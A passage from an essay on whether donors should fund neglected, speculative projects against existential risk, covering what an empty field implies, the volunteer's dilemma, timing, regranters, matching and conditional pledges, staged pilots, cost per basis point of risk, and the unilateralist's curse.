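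When no one else is working in a field, a donor does better to drop the formula and estimate directly what the first $1 million would achieve. The worked example does this by crediting the donor with the whole 1-in-1,000 chance of success, because the chance without her is zero. If she then raised her estimate because the project was neglected, she would count the same advantage twice.

### Projects that need a minimum size

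When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. A donor who raised the world's total spending from $1 million to $2 million would have had almost no chance of solving the problem, because $2 million could not pay to distribute a vaccine to billions of people. An increase from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have made the difference. Small early sums could have mattered only by attracting larger ones.

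*A cause can be too neglected* describes the difficulties facing the first people to work on a problem. They have no earlier work to build on and no experienced colleagues to teach them, and they have to explain the problem to donors who have never heard of it. Its author had looked into the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, and at first thought it an advantage that apparently no one was working on either. If a new cause needs $200,000 before it can do anything useful, a donor with $1 million has $800,000 left for the work itself if she funds one such cause, but nothing left if she divides the money among five.

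Economists expect firms in a competitive market to grow until growth stops making them more efficient, because a firm that could cut its costs by expanding would do so and undercut its rivals. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that charities may lack this pressure, since donors rarely know which charity would become more efficient with more money. A charity can then stay too small to work well. Feng expects diminishing returns mainly where each piece of work does good on its own, as with mosquito nets, and increasing returns where one piece makes the next more useful.

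The project in the worked example costs $1 million. A gift of half that amount is as cost-effective as a full one if it would provide half of the 1-in-1,000 chance. But if it would only pay for a laboratory with no staff, the donor needs to know where the rest of the money will come from before she gives anything.

### What a donor can infer from an empty field

Suppose donors hear about 1,000 projects. Of these, 100 are good, meaning they have the 1-in-1,000 chance of success that their backers claim, and the other 900 are hopeless. If 30 per cent of the good projects and 95 per cent of the hopeless ones stay unfunded, 30 good projects and 855 hopeless ones are left. Learning that a project is unfunded should therefore lower a donor's estimate of the chance that it is good from 10 per cent to 3.4 per cent (30 in 885).

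This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence:

P(good, given unfunded) = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 3.4%

The result depends mostly on how often good projects stay unfunded, since nearly all the bad ones do. The table applies three possible rates to the worked example.

| Good projects that stay unfunded | Chance that an unfunded project is good | Project's overall chance | Expected lives saved, compared with nets |
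|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5% | 1 in 10,500 | 3.9 times as many |
| 30% | 3.4% | 1 in 29,500 | 1.4 times as many |
| 5% | 0.6% | 1 in 172,000 | a quarter as many |

The project and the nets are equally good when about 21 per cent of good projects stay unfunded. A donor who thinks other funders miss fewer than that should buy nets. But her starting estimate has to ignore the lack of funding. If her 10 per cent came from the record of earlier projects that nobody else would fund, it already reflects the neglect, and she shouldn't lower it again.

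*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* takes the warning further. If all other funders knew as much as the donor and shared her values, they would move money towards whatever did the most good per dollar. An extra dollar would then do equal good in every funded cause and less in the unfunded ones, so neglect would be a reason not to give.

In the post's model, the next dollar given to a cause does (P + u)/x of good, where P is how important and tractable the cause looks to the donor, u is what she has failed to see, and x is what other funders have spent on it. Suppose two causes both look like a 10 to her, and other funders have spent 10 units on one and 1 unit on the other. If she has missed nothing, the next dollar is worth 10/10 = 1 in the larger cause and 10/1 = 10 in the smaller. But if the others stayed away from the smaller cause because they know that its u is −9,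 the next dollar there is worth only (10 − 9)/1 = 1.

### Why nobody has started

Neglect counts in a project's favour when its cause is unrelated to the project's quality, as both that post and *Neglectedness is not enough* argue. Neglect has at least four common explanations, and a donor can learn very different things from them.

Perhaps nobody else has thought of the project. Good and bad ideas alike go unfunded until someone thinks of them, so in this case the lack of other funders gives the donor almost no reason to lower her estimate of its chances. This explanation is most believable when a recent discovery has made the project possible, and much less so when any specialist would come up with the idea in an afternoon.

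Perhaps no one else is working on the project because nobody can charge for the benefit. If the project in the worked example succeeded, it would lower everyone's chance of dying in an extinction, whether or not they had paid. Suppose each of the 8.2 billion people alive would pay a dollar to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. The project, which costs $1 million, would then be worth $8.2 billion to them in total but only a dollar to each, so no one would fund it for their own benefit alone. Future generations, who may have the most to gain, can't pay for it.

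Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a short survey by a large grant-maker, gives a similar reason for philanthropists to consider such work. Governments and companies may have too little incentive to address unlikely, highly uncertain risks whose consequences everyone would share. At the time, the organisations working on these risks in general had budgets totalling a few million dollars a year. This kind of explanation applies equally to good and bad projects, so it supports a figure closer to 90 per cent than to 30 per cent in the table.

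Perhaps no one else is working on the project because it sounds odd or would look foolish afterwards. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Market efficiency of philanthropy* suggests that catastrophic risks attract too little money because people respond weakly to differences in scale. It also cites Paul Christiano's argument that philanthropists avoid projects that won't reliably look like good ideas in retrospect. A project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success will look like a waste of money 999 times out of 1,000, so a foundation officer who has to explain past grants to a board has a reason to avoid it even if it is excellent.

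An odd project may still have funders. In GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013), Karnofsky wrote that one or two eccentric donors can be enough to fill a gap. He also thought that someone who sees wonderful opportunities everywhere, and finds that the rest of the world has different values, has some reason to doubt her own values. A commenter, Brian Tomasik, replied that this depends on whether other people's values have the same aim as hers. If they don't, their lack of interest is weaker evidence that she has made a mistake.

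The last possibility is that experts examined the project and rejected it. Suppose they reject 90 per cent of bad projects and only 10 per cent of good ones. Rejection then lowers a project's chance of being good from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent, and the nets save about twice as many lives as the project. But experts reject projects for different reasons. If an engineer shows that a device would violate conservation of energy, that reason applies to any donor, whereas a professor may turn down a project because it won't produce a publication within three years, which is no evidence about whether it would work.

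### How to find out

In 2012 GiveWell became interested in meta-research, which studies how to make other research more reliable, but could not identify any major foundation working on it. When its staff looked more closely, they found several major funders with a specific interest in the subject, and others who funded such projects as part of the fields they concerned. GiveWell also expected the more far-fetched catastrophic risks to be neglected, but found that people were spending tens of millions of dollars on detecting asteroids. It concluded that there is "no substitute for doing the legwork" of finding out who works on a problem.

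A search by name alone will miss much of this work. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 post about back-of-the-envelope estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, gives the example of improving how institutions make decisions. Someone might measure its importance by the benefit of saner governments and companies, but count only the few people who describe their work in those words. The field then looks emptier than it is, because the count leaves out everyone else who makes institutions saner. The post recommends using the same definition of the problem to estimate its importance and to count the people working on it. It also warns that somebody may already have tried the approach and abandoned it.

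The donor can then ask the people best placed to do the work why they aren't doing it. She should ask which step they expect to fail, and check whether several of them name the same one without consulting each other. She can also look at the most similar project that has a paying customer. If hospitals already buy filters that remove viruses from the air, and nobody is developing a version for a plague that might kill everyone, the lack of a paying customer is probably the reason. If hospitals tried the filters and sent them back, there is probably another reason.

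### The missing large funder

A sceptic may say that if the project were any good, a large foundation would already be funding it. GiveWell's experience partly supports this. Its staff had expected donors to favour moving stories and leave many excellent projects unfunded, but found that major funders often supported the best-proven health programmes and that many foundation officers were well informed and analytical. The staff struggled to find a fully developed, compelling proposal that lacked money, though they thought this was largely because people tend to write proposals only after a funder has shown strong interest.

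Even so, Karnofsky did not believe all the good opportunities had gone. He thought hardly anybody compared causes systematically before choosing one, and that a lot of money went to causes far worse than the best ones. A reply on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, *How efficient is the charitable market*, guessed that charity is far less efficient than financial markets. One reason to expect this, according to Tomasik, is that investors all want money, whereas donors disagree about what counts as good.

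The sceptic's point matters more if the foundation has examined the project. Suppose the foundation funds 90 per cent of the good projects it examines and 5 per cent of the bad ones. If it examines every project, an unfunded one has a 1.2 per cent chance of being good. If it examines only a fifth of them, 82 per cent of the good projects and 99 per cent of the bad ones stay unfunded, and the chance rises to 8.4 per cent. A donor who learns that the foundation's staff have never heard of the project can therefore keep most of her original estimate.

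### Each waiting for another

A field can also be empty because people are waiting for each other to act. When a whole neighbourhood loses power, one phone call will bring the repair crew, but everyone can hope that a neighbour will make it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Each of n people gains b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Each person decides without knowing what the others will do.

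Suppose that each person holds back with the same probability, q.

1. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain.
2. Someone who holds back gets b unless all n − 1 others hold back too, which has probability qⁿ⁻¹. On average this is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹).
3. In equilibrium nobody can do better by switching, so the two options must be worth the same. That gives c = b × qⁿ⁻¹.
4. Each person therefore holds back with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

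If acting costs a tenth of what each person gains, the results are:

| People | Chance that each one holds back | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 98% | 9.8% |

More potential helpers make a rescue less likely, because each relies more on the rest. But the chance that nobody acts never exceeds the cost of acting divided by the benefit, so somebody will almost certainly act when the benefit is enormous compared with the cost.

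This makes waiting a poor explanation for why a project is neglected when several donors know about it and value it highly. In the worked example, an altruistic donor gives up nets that would save 200 people to fund a project that saves 8,200 in expectation, so c/b is 1/41. With ten such donors, each has a 66 per cent chance of holding back, but the chance that all ten do is only 1.6 per cent. If nobody has acted, it is more likely that the others have never heard of the project or don't believe the figures. Real people may wait longer than the model predicts.

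In the model, the value of a donor's gift also depends heavily on what others are about to do. In equilibrium, there is a 1-in-41 chance that none of the other nine will act. Her own gift therefore adds 8,200/41, or 200 expected lives, the same number she could have saved with nets. If she knew nobody else would act, it would add all 8,200.

The dilemma assumes that people can't coordinate, so the simplest remedy is for her to ask the other likely funders about their plans and tell them that she will pay on 1 June unless one of them has started by then. She may also learn that they consider the project harmful, in which case going ahead alone would expose her to the unilateralist's curse.

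### "No one is" and "no one will"

Cotton-Barratt points out that research nobody is doing now will probably be done later. A gift brings that work forward, so its value depends on how long the work would otherwise have been delayed. Suppose that success in the worked example would reduce the risk evenly over the next hundred years, and that someone else would fund the same project in ten years with the same result. The gift then adds only ten years of protection, which saves an expected 820 lives at about $1,220 each. If the other funder would have acted in two years, the gift saves an expected 164 lives at about $6,100 each. Nets, at $5,000 a life, save more lives per dollar if the delay is shorter than about two and a half years.

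This leaves out what the other funder does with the million dollars he no longer needs to spend. If he buys nets, they save 200 people, and her gift does more good than buying nets herself would have, however short the delay. GiveWell calls effects like this the "fungibility of good", meaning that progress on one problem can free up other people's money for other problems.

In a field that already has funding, the benefit of an early gift also fades as other funding grows. Cotton-Barratt imagines that spending on medical research grows by 3 per cent a year and adds about 0.6 months to healthy life expectancy each year. A gift that adds 3 per cent to the total today would put medicine about a year ahead. By the time total spending has doubled, about 23 years later, the same gift is only 1.5 per cent of the total, and the lead has shrunk to about half a year.

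To judge whether others will step in, a donor has to know why they haven't already. *Neglectedness is not enough* argues that neglect caused by poor reasoning tends to end sooner than neglect caused by a lack of concern for the victims, because people have their own reasons to think clearly about a danger once it seems real. It gives climate change and AI as examples. Government funding for biodefence also grew quickly. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began a programme on biological threats in 2000, when, by its estimate, the US government was spending about $50 million on strictly biodefence. By the 2010 budget that figure had reached $1.09 billion, and the foundation closed its programme. GiveWell was not persuaded that the foundation had caused the increase.

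Early work can still be useful despite such growth. The danger may arrive before the money does, and the first researchers may find the questions that later ones spend their careers on. A small early gift can also have a large effect for its size by persuading others to take the problem seriously.

### Starting early or waiting

A donor who waits can invest her money and give more later. If her investments grow at a rate i and total spending in the field grows at a rate g, then under logarithmic returns each dollar she sets aside now will do this much good after t years:

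k(1 + i)ᵗ / [x(1 + g)ᵗ]

If a donor invests a dollar at 5 per cent interest, she will have $1.63 in ten years. But suppose the field grows by 20 per cent a year, and the good a dollar does is inversely proportional to the field's size. Each dollar she gives in ten years will then do only 16 per cent as much good as a dollar given now, so the $1.63 will do about 26 per cent as much good as the original dollar would have done. Under this assumption, waiting does more good only when her investments grow faster than the field.

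The formula doesn't work for an empty field, where x is 0, but a rough comparison using the worked example shows that interest alone is a bad reason to wait. If the donor waits ten years, she loses a tenth of the protection, or 820 expected lives. Her $1 million grows to about $1.63 million, so she can fund the project and spend the other $630,000 on nets, which save about 126 people.

A better reason is that she may learn something. Take a donor who gives the backers a 1-in-10 chance of being right, and suppose that ten years would show whether they are. Ignoring interest, she has three options:

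- If she funds the project now, she saves 820 lives in expectation.
- If she waits, then funds the project if the backers were right and buys nets if they were wrong, she saves 918.
- If $50,000 of the budget pays for a test that settles the question now, and she buys nets with the remaining $950,000 if the backers fail it, she saves 991.

Waiting is better than funding the whole project at once, but only if evidence about whether it could work will emerge without the funder's help. In a busy field, other people's experiments might provide that evidence, but when no one else is working on the project, ten years may pass without anyone learning whether it could work, unless the answer comes from a neighbouring field or somebody pays for a test.

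## Paying for a project one cannot start

The donor in this argument can't carry out even a cheap test herself. Premise 4 is that she can pay someone who can. People with money to spare rarely have the skill to found a laboratory. A dentist who wanted to run the project in the worked example would need years of training and would give up her income in the meantime. Twenty-five dentists who kept working and gave $40,000 each would cover the project's $1 million budget.

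Being unable to do the work oneself is therefore a poor excuse for doing nothing. Suppose a woman who can't swim sees someone drowning, and a boatman beside her offers to row out for $20. Her inability to swim doesn't justify refusing to pay him. But the case is easy only because the boatman is there, needs only his fare, and plainly knows how to row. Premise 4 likewise assumes that a capable founder exists and needs only money, and that the donor can tell that both are true.

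### Whether money is what is missing

In 2023 Rethink Priorities published a list of twenty projects that might substantially reduce existential risk, partly to inspire possible founders. Three researchers had spent about 100 hours sorting through some 300 ideas. They warned funders that the value of most of these projects would depend heavily on the founding team. For some, such as helping rival AI companies coordinate on safety, they would encourage only a few well-placed people to try. A donor who wants to fund a project on such a list has nobody to pay until the project has a team.

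A donor can sometimes turn someone into a founder by offering financial security. A scientist with a mortgage, for example, may leave a university post if someone guarantees two years' salary. The donor can ask a possible founder what she would do next month if she had the money, and if she didn't. If she would start anyway, the gift adds less than it seems to. If she can't name anyone who would join her, money probably isn't the main obstacle.

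An online business owner earning several hundred thousand dollars a month was in almost exactly the position that premise 4 describes. In the LessWrong post *I make several million dollars per year and have hundreds of thousands of followers*, the owner asked how to use this money and influence to reduce existential risk from AI. One reader answered that people working on the really obvious good ideas didn't seem short of funds. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) said much the same about the projects with the best records, but named two groups, Palisade and Apollo, that were understaffed and paid their staff less than they could earn elsewhere.

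This is a problem for premise 4. If the projects an outsider can most easily recognise as good tend to have money already, she is least able to judge the ones that still need it.

### Judging work one does not understand

Several people who answered the business owner recommended their own work. One, whose company edits genes, admitted to "talking my own book". Another listed five research projects and warned that the list leaned towards ones the commenter was involved in. They may all have been sincere, but founders usually believe in their projects, so a donor can learn little from a founder's confidence.

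Asking for numbers doesn't remove the problem. Linch's *.01% Fund* (2022) proposed a fund for ambitious projects that came with estimates of how much they would reduce existential risk. A commenter recalled that ALLFED, a charity that plans how to feed people after a global disaster, had estimated its own cost-effectiveness, and that some funders liked it less because the estimates were high. Linch accepted that the fund might end up backing projects that, by their own estimates, "collectively save like 10 Earths", but thought that people who make their case in words exaggerate too, and that nobody notices because there are no numbers to add up.

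A donor can draw on other people's knowledge. A member of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk, advised the business owner to pick one or two promising organisations, ask publicly for criticism of them, and repeat this until a good option emerged. Another reader suggested making a few small gifts first and perhaps a large one by the end of the year. Public criticism works less well for a project that no one else is working on, because few people know enough about it to find its faults.

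She can also leave the choice to a fund or a regranter, a person who makes grants from a budget that donors provide. If 1,000 donors give $100 each and a regranter spends 40 hours deciding what to do with the $100,000, each donor benefits from all 40 hours of work, which amount to about two and a half minutes per donor.

But then she has to judge the regranter. The member of the Long-Term Future Fund who advised the business owner doubted that the fund was doing an amazing job of finding and vetting projects, and added that nobody else was doing a great job either. The fund tends to spend about an hour on each grant, according to *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), which was written some years before it was published. That may be enough time to reject a bad proposal, but it is not long to understand a new one.

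Some regranters publish their criteria, so a donor can check whether she agrees with them before she gives. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* describes the approach of a regranter who mostly makes grants of under $50,000, prefers people already seen doing good work to people with good applications, and doesn't much mind if a grantee is a friend. The regranter also thinks that superintelligent AI would almost certainly cause a catastrophe at anything like the current level of understanding, and so mostly declines to fund tests of AI models or research into how they work inside. A donor who puts the danger at 5 per cent might want a different regranter.

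### Gifts that are too small on their own

If a project can do nothing useful until it has $500,000 and the appeal stops at $300,000, a $100 gift may be wasted. A conditional pledge protects the donor:

1. The founder names a minimum sum and a deadline.
2. Donors promise money, but nobody pays yet.
3. If the promises reach the minimum by the deadline, everyone pays. Otherwise everyone keeps their money.

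On the crowdfunding website Kickstarter, donors pay what they pledged only if the appeal reaches its target. This removes the fear of paying for half a project, but each donor can still hope that others will give enough without them. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok suggested that if the appeal fails, the organiser should pay a small bonus to everyone who pledged. Someone who expects failure then has a reason to pledge, and if enough people do so the appeal succeeds. The organiser risks having to pay the bonuses, though. If 4,900 people pledge $100 each towards a target of $500,000, the appeal fails and a bonus of $5 each costs $24,500.

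In a donor lottery, people pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where it all goes. If 10,000 people put in $100 each, the donor has a 1-in-10,000 chance of directing $1 million. In expectation she directs $100, the same as if she had given alone. If she would choose the project in the worked example, her chance of preventing an extinction is also the same, at 1/10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in ten billion.

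The lottery winner can fund the whole project, and has good reason to spend a month investigating it first. The other 9,999 entrants don't need to investigate anything. The donor doesn't have to trust them, because on average she still directs as much money as she put in. But a lottery won't appeal to someone who ignores very low chances, since a stranger will almost certainly decide where her $100 goes.

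### If another funder would have paid anyway

A donor may also worry that her gift only saves somebody else the expense. Funders who know this may wait for one another. NunoSempere's essay describes two funders who agree on the best project but not on the second best. If one holds back, the other may pay for the best project, which leaves the first free to spend her money on something else. If both hold back, the project goes unfunded. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance to split the cost.

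A matching pledge is another way to share the cost. Jaan Tallinn matched gifts to the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the winter of 2010–11. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises him on grants, recommended about $1.6 million for the institute in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Nearly $1.4 million of this was a dollar-for-dollar match, which the institute could claim only by raising as much from other people by the end of 2025.

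A $100 gift to the institute would bring in another $100 only if other donors weren't going to claim the full match anyway. A donor who thought there was an even chance of a shortfall should have expected the gift to bring in $50 on average. Tallinn could also have given an unclaimed $50 to something else, so the gain is only how much more good it would do at the institute than wherever he would have given it instead. Unlike an all-or-nothing pledge, this kind of match doesn't return anyone's money if the total falls short of what the project needs.

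### Paying in stages

A $50,000 test helps a donor who doubts the project's backers, and it can also help one who accepts the worked example's 1-in-1,000 chance of success. Suppose the test is a pilot that the project has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and that any project that would have gone on to succeed passes it. If the donor pays the other $950,000 only after a pass, her expected cost falls from $1 million to $97,500 (50,000 + 0.05 × 950,000). The overall chance of success is still 1 in 1,000, but it rises to 1 in 50 once the project has passed, because every success comes from the 5 per cent of cases that pass.

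The cost per expected life saved falls from about $120 to $12. If the pilot is this accurate, the project now needs only a 1-in-421,000 chance of success to match nets at $5,000 a life, instead of 1 in 41,000.

Real pilots sometimes give the wrong result. Suppose this one still passes 5 per cent of the time but misses half of the eventual successes. The donor then saves 4,100 expected lives at about $24 each, which still looks much better than $120 each without the pilot. But if she spends the $902,500 she expects to have left over on nets, she saves only about 180 more people, for a total of 4,280. She would have saved an expected 8,200 by skipping the pilot. If she can instead find nine more projects like this one and run the same pilot on all ten, she saves an expected 41,000 lives for slightly less than $1 million. When nets are her only alternative, the pilot is worth running only if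 it misses fewer than about 1 in 45 of the eventual successes.

Staging also has practical drawbacks. Good researchers may not leave secure jobs for a three-month pilot, and a team that needs to pass a test may focus on it and neglect the problem. It helps if the donor and the founder agree on the test in advance and let someone else judge the result. They also have to know that the other $950,000 will be available if the pilot passes.

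Reading can come before a pilot and costs even less. Rethink Priorities estimated that its researchers would drop about 40 per cent of the ideas on their list after five to ten more hours of study. At $100 an hour, ten hours of study cost $1,000 per idea. If the researchers were right to drop those ideas, and each pilot would have cost $50,000, the study would save an average of $20,000 per idea studied.

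Asparouhova (2023) found the beginnings of a "seed stage" market for science, in which funders pay for early discovery and prototypes. Linch's proposed fund would have done the same for existential risk, with first grants of $30,000 to $10 million. Linch thought backing too many projects at this stage would do little damage, because larger funders could be stricter before they paid tens or hundreds of millions. Six months after publishing the proposal, Linch had no real plans to launch the fund.

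One scheme already in operation is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants Program. In February 2025 it had about 40 "speculators", each of whom could approve early grants alone, with a combined budget of about $20 million. A panel later evaluates the same applicants and deducts the early grant from its own award. If an applicant received $50,000 early and the panel recommends $120,000, the applicant gets another $70,000. If the panel recommends $20,000, the applicant keeps the $50,000 but gets nothing more.

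The panel's opinion also changes the speculator's budget. In the fund's example, a speculator with $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant, the panel values it highly, and the settlement adds $99,000, leaving her with $249,000. This gives her a reason to choose carefully, but it rewards her for predicting the panel's opinion, before anyone knows whether the grant reduced any risk.

### One enthusiast or a majority

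The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't require its panel to agree. Each "recommender" estimates how much good successive dollars would do for each applicant. An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money to whatever each values most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). They discuss the results and revise their estimates, and Tallinn has the final say. The process generally favours a project that excites at least one recommender over one that everybody mildly likes. In 2025 twelve recommenders awarded $34.33 million, well above the $10–20 million the fund had forecast. The total included $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, although at least two recommenders publicly disowned that recommendation.

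A simple model shows why a funder of unlikely projects might want such a rule. It uses the earlier mix of 100 good projects and 900 hopeless ones, each of which needs $1 million. Six judges assess the projects independently, and each likes 30 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the hopeless ones.

| Rule for funding a project | Good projects funded | Hopeless projects funded | Total cost | Cost per expected life |
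|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one judge likes it | 88 | 238 | $327 million | $450 |
| At least four judges like it | 7 | fewer than 1 | $7 million | $120 |

Requiring a majority of judges to back a project wastes almost no money but misses 93 of the 100 good projects. Funding any project that has one enthusiastic judge catches most of them, and even counting the wasted grants, it saves lives at a far lower cost than bed nets do. A funder with only $7 million should still require a majority. The advantage of the looser rule also shrinks if the judges think alike, and it may disappear if bad projects can cause harm as well as waste money.

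For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million and to announce its main recommendations in September. It guarantees consideration only to applicants for whom a speculator has already approved an early grant, and over 95 per cent of the applications that earlier panels evaluated had such a grant. Recommenders must at least skim every application that qualifies, but they don't have to evaluate it fully. A founder therefore needs a strong supporter among the speculators and usually another on the panel.

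Donors who want to choose projects themselves have other places to look. One reader pointed the business owner to Manifund, a website where founders post proposals publicly. The member of the Long-Term Future Fund suggested areas from which Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had recently withdrawn. Unlike a new project, one that has just lost its main funder may have a record that a donor can check.

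### What a hundredth of a percentage point should cost

Some funders and researchers have tried to estimate how much it is worth paying to reduce existential risk, usually as a cost per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk removed. In the worked example, the funder spends $1 million on a 1-in-1,000 chance of removing ten basis points, which comes to $100 million per expected basis point. With the accurate pilot, the cost falls to $9.75 million per expected basis point.

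| Standard | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| NunoSempere's level for eager funding | $5.4 million or less |
| NunoSempere's median estimate for technical AI safety research | $27 million |
| Linch's range for the proposed fund | $100 million to $1 billion |
| NunoSempere's level for rejection | more than about $3 billion |
| Equal to nets at $5,000 a life, counting only people now alive | $4.1 billion |
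| Open Philanthropy's estimate, as NunoSempere reports it | $20 billion |

NunoSempere calculates the strictest figure by assuming that all funders of this work spend all their money, between $3 billion and $15 billion, and eliminate the whole risk, which the essay puts at 7 to 30 per cent. The essay bases the rejection level on a hypothetical programme that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and lowers the risk from 100 per cent to zero. If a project costs more per basis point than the rejection level, the same approach couldn't solve the problem even with most of the world's help.

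NunoSempere would reject a project that costs $3.5 billion per basis point, even though it would beat nets. The essay's analogy is a pair of headphones worth at least $6,000 to their owner, who would be foolish to pay that much when he can get an excellent pair for under $500. Likewise, a donor who has decided to work against extinction should compare a project with the cheapest other way of reducing the risk. Technical AI safety research is nearly four times as cost-effective as the worked example if she pays for the whole project at once. With an accurate pilot, however, the example is almost three times as cost-effective as the research.

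These figures are all uncertain. Linch called the $100 million to $1 billion range off-the-cuff and warned against relying on it. The research estimate depends on a guess that the whole AI safety community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. SoGive, which commissioned the essay, thought the true figure could be higher.

Linch's range also applies to what a project would achieve "assuming everything goes well". On that reading, the worked example costs only $100,000 per basis point and passes easily, but it would pass just as easily if its chance of success were one in a billion. A donor who uses such a standard for unlikely projects first has to multiply the benefit of success by its probability.

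Measuring a project in basis points of risk can also mislead. A commenter on Linch's proposal imagined a project that removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction. If there is no other danger, the total risk falls by 100 basis points. If an independent disaster is 99 per cent likely anyway, the total falls by only one basis point, from 99.01 to 99 per cent. Yet the project raises humanity's chance of survival by the same proportion in both cases.

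### Whether anyone has to pay

Most people would say that the woman on the shore has a duty to pay the boatman. She loses only $20, the rescue will probably work, and the person drowning is in front of her. In the worked example, a $100 gift to the project has a one in ten billion chance of preventing an extinction. If the boatman admitted that his odds were that poor, few people would blame her for keeping her money. The project has far more lives at stake, but people dispute premise 5 because they disagree about whether that can make up for such odds.

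Premise 2 covers more projects than anyone could afford to fund, so at most it could support a duty to investigate a few of them or help pay for a test. A duty to pay a fair share is easier to defend than a duty to fund a whole project. If 10,000 people accept the argument, each person's share of the $1 million is $100. Someone might reasonably refuse to pay while the others do nothing, since her $100 could be wasted, but that reason doesn't apply to a pledge to pay only if the others do. If she believes the figures, she needs some other reason to refuse, such as a better use for the money.

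Whether she should give the project everything she donates is a separate question. In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton described a case in which a collapsing building is about to crush two children. You can save one or both, but either way you will lose your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, but wrong to save only one child when you could save both without further injury. By analogy, a donor may be free to keep her $100, but if she is going to give it away and thinks the project does more good than nets, it would be wrong to buy nets.

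The analogy with Horton's case is imperfect, because there the better option saves the same child as the worse one, and another child too. A donor who switches from nets to the project leaves some children without nets in return for a slight chance of saving everybody. She may reasonably think that those children have a claim on her that the project's higher expected value doesn't cancel, and divide her giving between the two. Someone who cares only about the total expected good has no such reason, and should give everything to the best option until additional money would do more good elsewhere.

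A donor may therefore fund a neglected project on these terms, and doing so is admirable if she has taken some trouble over it, but it is hard to show that she must. Her reasons for holding back would be much weaker after a successful pilot. The remaining $950,000 would then buy a 1-in-50 chance of success, worth 164,000 expected lives at about $6 each.

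## When a new project could do harm

A project meant to reduce existential risk could also increase it. A laboratory that studies deadly viruses in order to fight them may let one escape, and a campaign against a new weapon may give somebody the idea of building it. The argument so far has left out this possibility by assuming that a failed project loses only the money spent on it. Suppose the project in the worked example has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success and the same chance of raising the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage point. It would then be expected to cause as many deaths as it prevents, 8,200 each, so the donor's $1 million would have no expected net benefit.

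### Weighing a small hope against a small danger

| Chance of raising the risk by 0.1 point | Net expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| None | 8,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,380 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4,100 |
| 1 in 1,025 | 200 (the same as nets) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 500 | −8,200 |

The project is a better use of money than bed nets as long as harm is slightly less likely than success. But when nobody has tried a project, few people could tell a 1-in-2,000 chance of harm from a 1-in-500 chance. The harm could also be larger than the benefit. If the harm were a full percentage point increase in existential risk, a 1-in-10,000 chance of it would cancel all the expected good.

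Premise 2 requires only that nobody know the chance of success to be negligible. An opponent can reply that nobody knows the chance of harm to be negligible either, and that this is as strong a reason to refuse funding as the premise is to provide it. A donor who takes a 1-in-1,000 chance of success seriously can't dismiss a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm as too unlikely to matter.

Counting future generations doesn't help the funder decide, because it multiplies the good and the harm by the same number. On Bostrom's low figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the project does more good than bed nets if its chance of success exceeds its chance of harm by 1 in 50 billion. If harm is more likely by 1 in a billion, the project does far more damage than nets do good. As the stakes rise, the decision depends more on whether success or harm is more likely, and neither chance has been measured.

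The possibility of harm also weakens the case for funding any project that excites a single judge. In the earlier model, following that rule meant funding 88 good projects and 238 hopeless ones, and it still saved lives cheaply. If each hopeless project had a 1-in-2,700 chance of raising the risk by 0.1 percentage point, the expected harm would cancel all the good.

### The unilateralist's curse

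Suppose five foundations are each deciding whether to fund spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, which would cool the Earth but might disrupt rainfall. All five want what is best for everyone. The project would in fact do more harm than good, with a value of −1. Each foundation makes its own estimate of that value, with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

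1. A foundation backs the project if its estimate is above 0, which requires an error of more than +1.
2. That happens 16 per cent of the time.
3. All five decline with probability 0.84⁵, or about 42 per cent.
4. At least one therefore pays 58 per cent of the time, and one is enough.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimates the prize's value. Even if no foundation is selfish or biased and their estimates are right on average, the most optimistic one determines whether the project goes ahead. That happens 82 per cent of the time with ten foundations and 97 per cent with twenty.

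In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

Fundraising can guard against the curse or make it worse. In a talk on avoiding accidental harm, Dalton and Vollmer (2018) describe asking for money as a "sanity check", because donors also have to think the project is a good idea. That works if the founder asks one or two careful donors. If she asks twenty and needs only one to agree, she is likely to get her money from the donor who most overestimates the project.

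### Lifting the curse

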